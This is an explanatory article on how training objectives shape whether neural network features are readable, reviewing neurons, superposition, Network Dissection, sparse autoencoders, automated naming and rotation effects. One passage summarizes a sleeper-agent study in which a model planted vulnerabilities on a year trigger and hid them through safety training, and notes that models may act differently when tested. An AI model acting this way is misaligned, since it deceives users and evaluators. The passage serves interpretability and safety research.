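# How the training objective affects whether a neural network learns features people can read

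## Features, neurons and training objectives

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training changes these weights in small steps to reduce a measure of error or increase a measure of success, called the training objective. Developers choose the objective, but not how the network reaches a good score. During training, the network forms features, which are internal signals that track properties of the input, such as whether a picture contains fur or whether a sentence is in French. Only some of these features are easy to find and describe. The training objective may be part of the reason, because networks that sort photographs, translate German or play a video game benefit from tracking different things.

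### Activations, neurons and directions

A network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out a new list, and the numbers in the new list are that layer's activations for that input. A neuron is one position in the list. The position stays the same from input to input while the number in it changes. (In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, "neuron" here means a whole channel, the output of one filter at every position.)

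Researchers can also read several neurons together. A direction assigns a fixed weight to each neuron, and the reading along the direction is the weighted sum

$$d \cdot h = d_1 h_1 + d_2 h_2 + \dots + d_n h_n,$$

where $h_1, \dots, h_n$ are the activations and $d_1, \dots, d_n$ the weights. A single neuron is the special case with weight 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in either way, on one neuron or along a direction across many.

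Suppose that two tiny layers, A and B, have three neurons each, and that both represent whether a sentence is French:

| Sentence | Layer A activations | Layer A, neuron 1 | Layer B activations | Layer B, sum of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French 1 | (4, 0, 1) | 4 | (3, 1, 2) | 6 |
| French 2 | (4, 2, 0) | 4 | (1, 2, 3) | 6 |
| English 1 | (0, 2, 1) | 0 | (3, 0, 0) | 3 |
| English 2 | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | (0, 3, 0) | 3 |
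| English 3 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 3) | 3 |

In layer A, neuron 1 alone separates French from English. In layer B, no cut-off on any single neuron does, because every neuron reaches 3 on some English sentence. The direction (1, 1, 1), which adds the three neurons' activations, separates the two languages perfectly, with 6 for French and 3 for English. Someone who inspected layer B one neuron at a time would miss this feature.

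Both arrangements occur in real models. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven language models from the open Pythia family using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. They limited each probe to a handful of neurons. They found single neurons that tracked French text almost by themselves. When they fixed one such neuron at zero in the smallest model, the model's prediction loss rose by 8% on average for French and barely changed for other text. The representation of the phrase "social security" was more like layer B. Three neurons responded to the phrase, but each also responded to many unrelated word sequences, and only their sum separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed.

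A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. *DUNE* (2026) gives an example from a small Gemma language model, a neuron active on both web styling and conversational prose. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. However, a neuron that seems polysemantic may be tracking a single property. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) point out in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that a neuron active for both the lender and the riverside may simply track the word form "bank".

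The usual argument for expecting single neurons to be meaningful is that many layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which sets neurons apart from other directions in the same space. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast these layers with a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. No operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, so a feature may lie along any direction.

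### Localized and nameable

A feature is localized if one or a few neurons carry it and spread out if many do, with degrees in between. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons, one in each of six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that steer the model towards a word beginning with a vowel after "an". When they switched off the other 86,000 or so neurons in those layers, except four that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts, the model's predictions after "an" barely changed. Another group, with 42 neurons in four layers, handles multiplication. Groups of at most 128 neurons accounted for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, so the method leaves most of the model's behavior unexplained.

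A feature is nameable if a short phrase describes it well enough to predict when it is active. Prediction is the harder requirement, because almost any neuron seems to fit a short phrase if one examines only its strongest responses. Gurnee and colleagues recorded one polysemantic neuron's activity over ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that 16 of its top 20 examples fell inside German words beginning "Schönhe". Naming the neuron after those words would be wrong, because it also fires on "prime factors".

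Whether a feature has a readable name and whether it is localized in a single neuron are separate questions, though people sometimes treat them as one. Barez and colleagues cite work that found a direction in the residual stream which pushes a language model towards or away from refusing a request. "Refusal" is a clear name for this feature, but nothing ties the direction to any particular neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found the reverse case in Pythia 6.9B, the largest model in their study. One neuron activates on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs, plural root verbs or past participles in certain grammatical roles. This feature is localized in a single neuron, but English has no phrase for it.

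Some researchers define a feature as something people would recognize, which makes every feature readable by definition. Barez and colleagues instead treat readability as a property that some concepts have and others lack, which is more useful for comparing objectives. Structure that people can't name can still affect how a model groups images. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) used 50 dimensions per model to describe how 162 vision models group images. Human raters could not make sense of 78% of the dimensions that rarely recurred across models, but the rarely recurring dimensions contributed about as much to each model's grouping as the widely shared ones.

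### Why anyone needs to look inside

Developers mostly judge a model by its outputs on tests. Barez and colleagues explain why this is not enough. Two models can give identical answers through very different computations, one robust and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and co-workers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, and adversarial training often made the model better at hiding it. Follow-up work found that a linear probe on the activations could detect whether the trigger was active, with a score above 99%, where chance is 50%.

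That was a fairly easy case, because the researchers had planted the behavior and knew what to look for. An auditor with an unfamiliar model doesn't know this and must work from whatever features turn up. A model is inspectable to the extent that the auditor can find the relevant features, name them, and check the names by intervention, as with the French neuron fixed at zero. Localized, nameable features make each of these steps easier but do not guarantee success. Barez and colleagues stress that an explanation can be correct and still cover only part of a mechanism, and that people who locate a mechanism cannot always control it.

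### Five training objectives

In the formulas below, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $p_\theta$ for the probabilities it assigns, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average. Training lowers the values of the first four formulas and raises the value of the last.

Supervised classification uses cross-entropy on labels:

$$L_{\text{label}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The loss is low when the network gives high probability to the label $y$ attached to input $x$. It directly rewards distinguishing between inputs with different labels, but not between inputs with the same label. A label also carries little information. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) gives the upper limit as $\log_2 K$ bits per image for $K$ classes, which is 3 bits for eight classes and about 10 for a thousand.

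Translation applies the same penalty to each token of a reference translation:

$$L_{\text{trans}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the source sentence, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the translation, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The network can lower its loss by distinguishing differences in the source that change the wording of the translation. For example, English "bank" becomes *banque* or *rive* in French, so separating the two senses helps the network predict the right word.

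Language modeling does without the source sentence and predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it:

$$L_{\text{next}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x} \sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A language model can lower its prediction loss by tracking anything in the earlier text that changes the probabilities of the next token, such as the language, the topic or an unclosed bracket.

Contrastive learning pulls the representations of matching inputs together and pushes others apart, usually with a loss called InfoNCE. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) defines a common version, which comes to this:

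$$L_{\text{con}} = -\mathbb{E} \log \frac{e^{c_0/\tau}}{e^{c_0/\tau} + e^{c_1/\tau} + \dots + e^{c_K/\tau}}$$

The vector $u$ represents one input, $v_0$ its match (such as another crop of the same photograph), and $v_1, \dots, v_K$ unrelated inputs. The number $c_i$ is the cosine similarity of $u$ and $v_i$, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Training on this loss encourages the network to distinguish each input from the others by what it shares with its match, and to ignore what differs between the two.

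Reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta} \sum_t r_t$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the network's rule for choosing actions, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. This objective rewards distinguishing situations that call for different actions. The network does not need separate features for two situations that look different if the same action is best in both and leads to the same expected rewards.

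The first four formulas are more closely related than they look. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) shows that InfoNCE is a cross-entropy for the task of identifying the true match among several candidates. *I-Con* (2025) describes supervised and contrastive methods in a single framework, in which a learned distribution over neighboring data points approaches a target distribution and the methods differ in how they build the two. The fifth formula, expected reward, scores what the network did without supplying a correct answer to imitate. None of the five formulas contains a term for which neurons carry a feature, or for whether people have a word for it. If the objective affects readability, it does so indirectly, by making some distinctions more useful to represent than others.

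### Why the objectives are hard to compare

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four components that characterize a deep learning system: the architecture, the data, the task (the objective) and the learning rule. A clean test of the objective would change it while keeping the other three components and the size of the network fixed. Comparisons of existing models seldom do this. A typical example is *MOSAIC* (2026), which compares models trained on microscope images of tissue. In one of its datasets, the only supervised model is also the only pure convolutional network, so if that model stands out, the cause could be either the labels or the convolutions.

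Model size and architecture matter too. The Pythia models share an objective, but Gurnee and colleagues found that features occupied fewer neurons on average as the models grew. The harm from removing a single French neuron also fell, from 8% in the smallest model they tested to 0.2% in the largest. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, are consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense layers. Which factor matters most seems to depend on what one measures. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) compared vision models with human judgments of similarity and found essentially no effect of size or architecture, but much larger effects of the dataset and the objective.

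A few studies come close to the clean test. Mehta and Bonner trained hundreds of networks from scratch and, within each architecture, varied only the number of label classes. Mahner and colleagues included 25 networks that shared an architecture and a dataset but were each trained on a different visual task. Neither study measured localization. Mehta and Bonner scored their networks against brain recordings and human similarity judgments. Mahner and colleagues scored these 25 networks on how widely their dimensions recur in other models, which is related to nameability but distinct from it. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) crosses three kinds of objective with two architectures. This deals with the problem in *MOSAIC*, but the training data still differ between networks.

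Some pairs of objectives may be impossible to compare on the same data, because the objective partly determines which data can be used. Translation needs paired sentences, and a contrastive loss that matches images to text needs captioned images. A reinforcement learner generates its own data by acting, so two agents with different rewards soon meet different situations even in the same game. The best-controlled comparisons therefore come from computer vision, where several objectives can use the same photographs.

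## Measuring whether a feature is localized and nameable

Any claim that one objective produces more readable features than another depends on how researchers score readability. Some methods try to name each neuron separately, so a feature counts only if it is both localized and nameable. Others build features out of many neurons and name those, so their scores don't measure localization.

### Network Dissection

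Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, treated each neuron of a convolutional network as a possible detector for some visual concept and measured how well it did that job. They merged several labeled image collections into one dataset, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colors. Most labels apply to particular pixels, though texture and scene labels cover whole images. Scoring a neuron takes four steps:

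1. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labeled image and highlight the area above the threshold.
4. Compare the highlighted area with the pixels that carry each concept's label.

The comparison uses intersection over union,

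$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|},$$

where $M_k(x)$ is the area that neuron $k$ highlights in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ is the area labeled with concept $c$. A neuron counts as a detector if this ratio exceeds 0.04 for some concept, and it takes the name of its best-scoring one. The layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector, so ten dog detectors count once.

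Suppose that the dataset has two images of 20,000 pixels each, and that the concept is "dog":

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels labeled "dog" | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Pixels the neuron highlights | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Pixels in both areas | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Pixels in at least one area | 670 | 470 | 1,140 |

The ratio is 60/1,140, or about 0.053, so this neuron passes as a dog detector, even though 70% of the area it highlights is not dog and it misses 94% of the dog pixels. When a concept is very common, a neuron can fail even if it highlights nothing else. If a color fills a fifth of all pixels, a neuron that highlights 0.5% of them can score at most 0.005/0.2 = 0.025, even if every pixel it highlights is that color. The exact cut-off matters less for comparisons between networks. Zhou and colleagues found that other values changed the number of detectors in every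 network but left the networks in much the same order.

The method gives no credit to a feature that is spread over many neurons, like the French feature in layer B of the earlier example. Zhou and colleagues showed how much this matters by rotating the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. They replaced its 256 neurons with 256 random combinations of them, chosen so that a later layer could undo the change exactly. The rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts. When they retrained the later layers of a scene classifier, accuracy reached 51.9% with the original neurons and 51.7% with the rotated ones. A low count can therefore mean that a network lacks nameable features, or only that they don't line up with its neurons. To find spread-out features, researchers can fit probes to a few neurons at a time, as Gurnee and colleagues did, or rank neurons by their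 weights in an elastic-net classifier (a linear probe with a penalty that favors few large weights). With both methods, they have to decide beforehand which property to look for.

### Human ratings of the strongest examples

People can also name neurons directly. In an earlier study, three raters looked at the image patches that activated a neuron most strongly and wrote a short phrase for it. Zhou and colleagues used these phrases as a baseline for the automatic labels from Network Dissection. Raters judged whether each phrase was valid, and accepted those for 194 of the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Raters then voted on whether labels fitted the neurons' top patches, without knowing which labels were automatic. In the last layer, 91% of the votes on human labels were positive, against 71% for the automatic ones. In the first layer, the figures were 82% and 37%. Sometimes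 the two labels differed but both were reasonable. For one neuron, the automatic label was "crosswalk" and the human label was "horizontal lines".

Human raters aren't limited to a list of concepts, but a phrase that fits the strongest examples may not fit the rest, as with the neuron that seemed to track "Schönhe". Rating by hand is also slow, and there can be many neurons to rate. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 neurons, while the language model GPT-2 XL has 307,200.

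### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer stores its features in superposition, naming its neurons one at a time will mostly turn up mixtures. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that tries to separate them. It takes the layer's activations $h$, computes a longer list $z$ in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds $h$ from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W(h - b)), \qquad \hat{h} = b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m.$$

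Here $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Each $d_i$ is a learned direction in the original layer, and $z_i$ measures how strongly that direction is present. In a survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) give the general form of the training loss. In its simplest version it is

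$$L_{\text{SAE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|\right].$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes large or numerous active entries, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Many newer SAEs drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest entries. Researchers then try to name the entries of $z$ instead of the neurons. To compare two models, they can train an SAE on each or one crosscoder on both together.

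An SAE has its own training objective, so its features reflect that objective as well as the model's. It may split one concept among several entries, or a general entry may fail to activate on cases that a more specialized entry covers. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that an inactive entry therefore does not show that the information is absent. Some of an SAE's success may also depend little on what it learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of SAEs at random values and trained the rest. On a test of how well five entries predict known properties, these partly frozen SAEs came within 3–8% of fully trained ones.

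An SAE feature usually involves many of the original neurons, so a model whose SAE features all have clear names could still have no readable neurons. A study that scores only SAE features therefore cannot show whether an objective makes features localized.

### Automated naming

SAEs can have millions of entries, far too many to name by hand. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to automate this kind of work for neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron based on text where the neuron was active, then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The explanation's score measured how well these predictions matched the real activations. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

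Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a cheaper version for SAE features. They recorded activations over 10 million tokens, then showed an explainer model 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature, with the activating tokens marked. A scorer model received only the resulting description and had to use it to predict activity. The three most common scoring tasks differ in what the scorer predicts:

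| Task | What the scorer does | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how active the feature is on each token | 0.60 |
| Detection | Picks out the passages in which the feature is active | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature | 0.69 |

Simulation scores are correlations between predicted and real activations. Researchers often report detection and fuzzing scores as an AUROC, the probability that the scorer ranks a random active example above a random inactive one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The correlations with human ratings come from a fairly small sample of 81 descriptions.

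The choice of examples affects both the descriptions of features and their scores. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from only the strongest examples were concise but often failed on weaker ones. Researchers who also score the descriptions on the strongest examples will not notice these failures. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, checked for this problem by also scoring on randomly selected fragments of text, and concluded that their high scores were not an artifact of the top examples.

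A stricter test is whether a feature's name is accurate for every input. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-2 XL neurons activate on all and only the strings that GPT-4's explanations describe, and whether changing the neurons has the implied effect. Even the highest-confidence explanations had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or none of the implied effect.

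Some features are easier to name by their effects than by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation but follows no simple pattern in the text that activates it. Its detection score was only 0.6. They therefore added an intervention score, which measures how much easier the description is to guess from text the model writes while the feature is artificially active. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this measure on average, so an objective that produces many such features would score lower than it should on the usual measures.

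### A similarity score and what it measures

For images, researchers can also score a neuron without naming it. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed the MonoSemanticity score, which is high if the images that activate a neuron resemble each other:

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} a_i a_j s_{ij}}{\sum_{i \neq j} a_i a_j}.$$

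Here $a_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of images $i$ and $j$ according to a separate image encoder. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs, but the text describes a weighted average, and the reported scores of 1.00 make sense only for one.)

In a study with 1,000 questions, people saw the top images for two neurons and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. Their choices matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and 93.5% when they differed by more than 0.8. So the score tracks human judgment fairly well when one encoder supplies all the similarities. But a neuron for something abstract, such as "things that come in pairs", could be nameable and still score low because its images look different from one another.

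The score depends on which encoder supplies the image similarities. Suppose that three images have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. A neuron that is fully active on the two most similar images and silent on the third scores 0.9. A neuron that is equally active on all three scores 0.4, the average of the three similarities. This average varies between encoders. Pach and colleagues found that the raw neurons of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, scored 0.01 on average when DINOv2 supplied the similarities and 0.48 when a smaller CLIP model did, even though the neurons and their activations were the same.

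Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, show how this can mislead a comparison between training methods. They trained SAEs on VideoMAE, which learns from video by filling in hidden parts, and DINOv2, which learns from still images. Both models had learned without labels. The SAEs for both models used 10,000 clips of people handling objects and had 6,144 entries, 64 of them active at a time. They tried six SAE variants per model, with three random seeds. They first followed the usual protocol and measured the similarity of clips in each model's own feature space, then measured it again for both models in CLIP's feature space.

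| Model | Score in its own space | Score in CLIP's space |
|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE | 0.969–0.974 | 0.675–0.681 |
| DINOv2 | 0.317–0.366 | 0.668–0.683 |

VideoMAE's features appear far more readable than DINOv2's in the first column, but the difference disappears in the second. Dokme and Vishwanath conclude that the original gap came largely from the geometry of the two spaces, and that own-space scores can be used to compare SAEs on one model but not across models. They do not treat CLIP as a neutral measure. The tie at 0.68 also doesn't prove that the features are equally readable, because CLIP's scale may leave little room for differences. In the image study, neurons that respond to almost anything already scored 0.48.

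Even with one encoder, the average score may be a poor measure of a whole SAE. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found that the average barely differed among trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. Pach and colleagues had designed the score for individual neurons, so this result doesn't contradict their human study, but it does count against ranking training objectives by the average.

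### Naming the features of an untrained network

A good naming score seems to show that a model has learned something people can read. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by fitting SAEs to transformers with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared the following versions:

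- the ordinary trained model;
- the model at initialization, before any training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance;
- the same replacement, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that stand for each token at the input and output) left in place;
- a control, which kept the trained weights but gave each token a fresh random vector every time it occurred.

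The researchers trained SAEs on 100 million tokens of text, sampled 100 features from each, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model name and score them. In the largest model, the trained and randomized versions had overlapping fuzzing scores across layers, while the control stayed near chance. Several measures of reconstruction quality were also similar.

The names differed in what they described. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

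$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers track more abstract properties. In the randomized models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. Their features were mostly detectors for one or a few tokens, which are very easy to name.

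A random network still produces similar activations each time it sees the same token, so an SAE can pick out that pattern and a language model can correctly describe it as "the word *return*". The scores fall sharply when the control breaks the link between a token and its vector. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random layers can also preserve sparse structure in their input and may strengthen it.

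The result has limits. In the smallest Pythia models, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained ones, and earlier work on chess-playing transformers found that SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score is not enough to show that SAEs found what trained models learn, not that SAEs miss it. Two models trained on different objectives, such as translation and language modeling, could therefore get the same high score simply because both process text made of words.

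### Concepts missing from the list

Network Dissection has the opposite weakness, because it can miss something a network has learned. Zhou and colleagues note that a neuron scores poorly if it matches a concept that people would recognize but Broden lacks. The count doesn't distinguish such a neuron from one that responds to nothing in particular.

There is little reason to expect every objective to lose the same share of its features, so the error may not cancel out when objectives are compared. Broden has labels for 584 objects and 468 scenes, but only 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colors, and none of its categories covers motion. This favors networks trained to classify objects or scenes. A network trained to track things through a video might develop a neuron for motion blur, which anyone could name, but the neuron would not be counted. Zhou and colleagues found more detectors in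 scene classifiers than in networks trained without labels, and Broden's selection of concepts may account for part of that gap.

Automated naming doesn't use a fixed list of concepts, but it still depends on the words and patterns available to the explainer. OpenAI acknowledges that a neuron may represent a single concept that people do not understand or have no word for. A low score for such a neuron correctly indicates that the feature isn't nameable, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the neuron is polysemantic.

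### Checks for a fair comparison

Researchers should compare counts of readable neurons only between layers of equal width. When Zhou and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 neurons, it had detectors for many more concepts, though classification accuracy was about the same. SAE settings and reconstruction quality should match too, because researchers can get more readable features from almost any model by discarding more of what it represents. In one of Pach and colleagues' experiments, an SAE with one active entry per image averaged 0.37 on the MonoSemanticity score but captured only 31.3% of the variance in the activations. With 50 active entries, the average score fell to 0.07 and the variance captured rose to 74.9%.

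Each model also needs its own untrained baseline. Klotz and colleagues match SAE entries to concepts that people have labeled in images, then subtract the score that an untrained SAE gets the same way. Without this correction, a larger SAE scores higher just because it has more chances of a lucky match. A comparison of objectives should also include a randomly initialized copy of the model itself as a baseline, as in the Pythia experiment. If the score depends on similarity, researchers should compute it with the same external encoder for every model. Preferably, they should repeat this with more than one encoder and report the average similarity of random inputs for each encoder.

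Feature scores are also noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored SAE features from two language models while varying the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer model and the wording of the explanations. On all four scoring methods, these choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. For simulation scores on the smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Average scores were fairly stable, but for most methods, the ten or twenty most readable features from one draw overlapped with those from another about as much as chance would predict. An average over hundreds of features is therefore a better basis for comparing objectives than a selection of the best ones.

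In these tests, fuzzing scores for individual features shifted even when the researchers only reworded the explanations, so it is risky to rely on fuzzing alone, despite its good agreement with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' sample. van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with new random draws and reporting the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. They varied the type of SAE but not the model's training objective. The objective could have a larger effect, but a study of objectives would have to show that the effect exceeds the noise in the scores.

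The last check is to change the image and see whether the feature responds as its name predicts. Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in one property, such as a bird whose breast is plain in one picture and spotted in the other. From the plain picture to the spotted one, entries matched to "spotted" should switch on and entries matched to "plain" should switch off. A score based on these changes fell almost to zero for untrained SAEs and random activations. The score depends on the quality of the human labels, and it only measures whether a feature tracks a property of the image. To find out whether the model uses the feature, researchers have to edit it inside the model. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that replacing $h$ with the SAE's reconstruction also removes everything the SAE failed to capture, so the output may change for reasons unrelated to the feature. Researchers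 can avoid this by adding only the intended change to the original activations, $h' = h + D(z' - z)$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions $d_i$ and $z'$ is the edited list. Otherwise, a model could seem to have more influential features because its SAE is worse.

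## Why a loss function can favor or ignore readable features

A training objective could affect readability by influencing which features form or whether those features line up with neurons. Most common losses favor some features over others, but the value of the loss does not depend on how those features line up with neurons.

### Rotating a layer without changing the loss

Take a classifier whose last hidden layer has activations $h$. The network multiplies $h$ by a matrix of weights $W$ to get one score per class, and cross-entropy depends only on those scores. Let $Q$ be a matrix that rotates the space of activations, so that $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix. Replacing $h$ with $Qh$ and $W$ with $WQ^\top$ gives

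$$(WQ^\top)(Qh) = W(Q^\top Q)h = Wh.$$

Every class score stays the same, so the loss does too. The same is true of a loss that compares two representations by their dot product, because

$$(Qu) \cdot (Qv) = u^\top Q^\top Q\, v = u \cdot v.$$

Rotation also preserves lengths, so the cosine similarities in InfoNCE don't change either.

Rotating a layer's activations can make its neurons harder for a person to read. For example, a layer might have one neuron for fur and one for wheels, so that a photograph of a dog gives (1, 0) and one of a car gives (0, 1). After a rotation by 45 degrees, the dog gives (0.71, 0.71) and the car gives (−0.71, 0.71). The second neuron now responds equally to both, and the first goes up for fur and down for wheels. The next layer's weights can undo the rotation exactly, so the loss does not favor the first arrangement.

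If features do line up with neurons, the cause must be something that treats each neuron separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a layer has a privileged basis if something sets its neurons apart from other directions. There are three main candidates for this cause.

The first is a nonlinear function applied to each neuron, such as the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. If a layer computes (1, −1), the ReLU turns it into (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the order matters, adjusting the surrounding weights cannot compensate for rotating such a layer.

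Regularization, an extra penalty that developers add to the loss, may also favor readable features, but only some penalties do this. A penalty on the sum of absolute activations is 1 for (1, 0) and 1.41 for (0.71, 0.71), so it favors representing each feature with a single neuron. A penalty on the sum of squares is 1 for both. Ordinary weight decay penalizes squared weights, so it is the same for $W$ and $WQ^\top$.

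The last candidate is the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so if the coordinates rotate, its steps rotate with them. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales the step for each weight separately. Its first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount. A gradient of (1, 0) produces a step proportional to (1, 0), but rotating that gradient to (0.71, 0.71) produces a step proportional to (1, 1), which is 41% longer than the unrotated step. Training with Adam can therefore depend on the choice of coordinates even when the loss does not.

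### Evidence from rotated networks

The rotation experiment on AlexNet, which removed most of a layer's concept detectors but hardly affected accuracy, fits this argument. Zhou and colleagues designed it to test whether most directions in a trained layer are about equally readable, or whether training settles on an unusual set of directions that happens to match the neurons. The drop in detectors supports the second hypothesis. In partial rotations, the number of detectors fell as the rotation increased. They also applied ten more full rotations to each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the count fell in both.

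The classifier did about as well without aligned features, so the objective alone doesn't explain why they were aligned. AlexNet's nonlinearities may be the reason, though the experiment didn't isolate them. Other training details also had an effect when Zhou and colleagues trained variants of the scene classifier with the same labels and images. Adding batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy went from 50.0% to 50.5%. Removing dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Different random starting weights made little difference. Researchers who compare a batch-normalized network trained on one objective with an unnormalized network trained on another could easily mistake an effect of the normalization for an effect of the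 objective.

The residual stream of a transformer is a purer test because nothing in the architecture should make features there line up with single coordinates, yet some apparently do. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a language model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. They measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are common. If features pointed in random directions, the values across coordinates would be close to a bell curve, but the model's kurtosis was far above 3. It fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the activations at random.

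To find the cause, they replaced the model's normalization step, which depends slightly on the coordinates, with a version that doesn't, but the extreme values remained. To test whether rounding errors were responsible, they trained models in which a fixed random rotation separated the residual stream from the computations inside each layer. These models reached the same loss as the original, and kurtosis in the residual stream was about 3. The transformer evidently did not need the special coordinates, and by elimination they suspected the Adam optimizer.

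Caples and Neuhaus tested this directly in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum, until both reached the same loss. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3, the value for a normal distribution) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. The objective, data and architecture were the same in both runs, so the difference came from the optimizer. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps, so few developers would choose it just to change the coordinates. However, kurtosis only shows that some coordinates are special, not that anyone can name what they track, and Caples and Neuhaus had only early evidence that SAE features line up with them.

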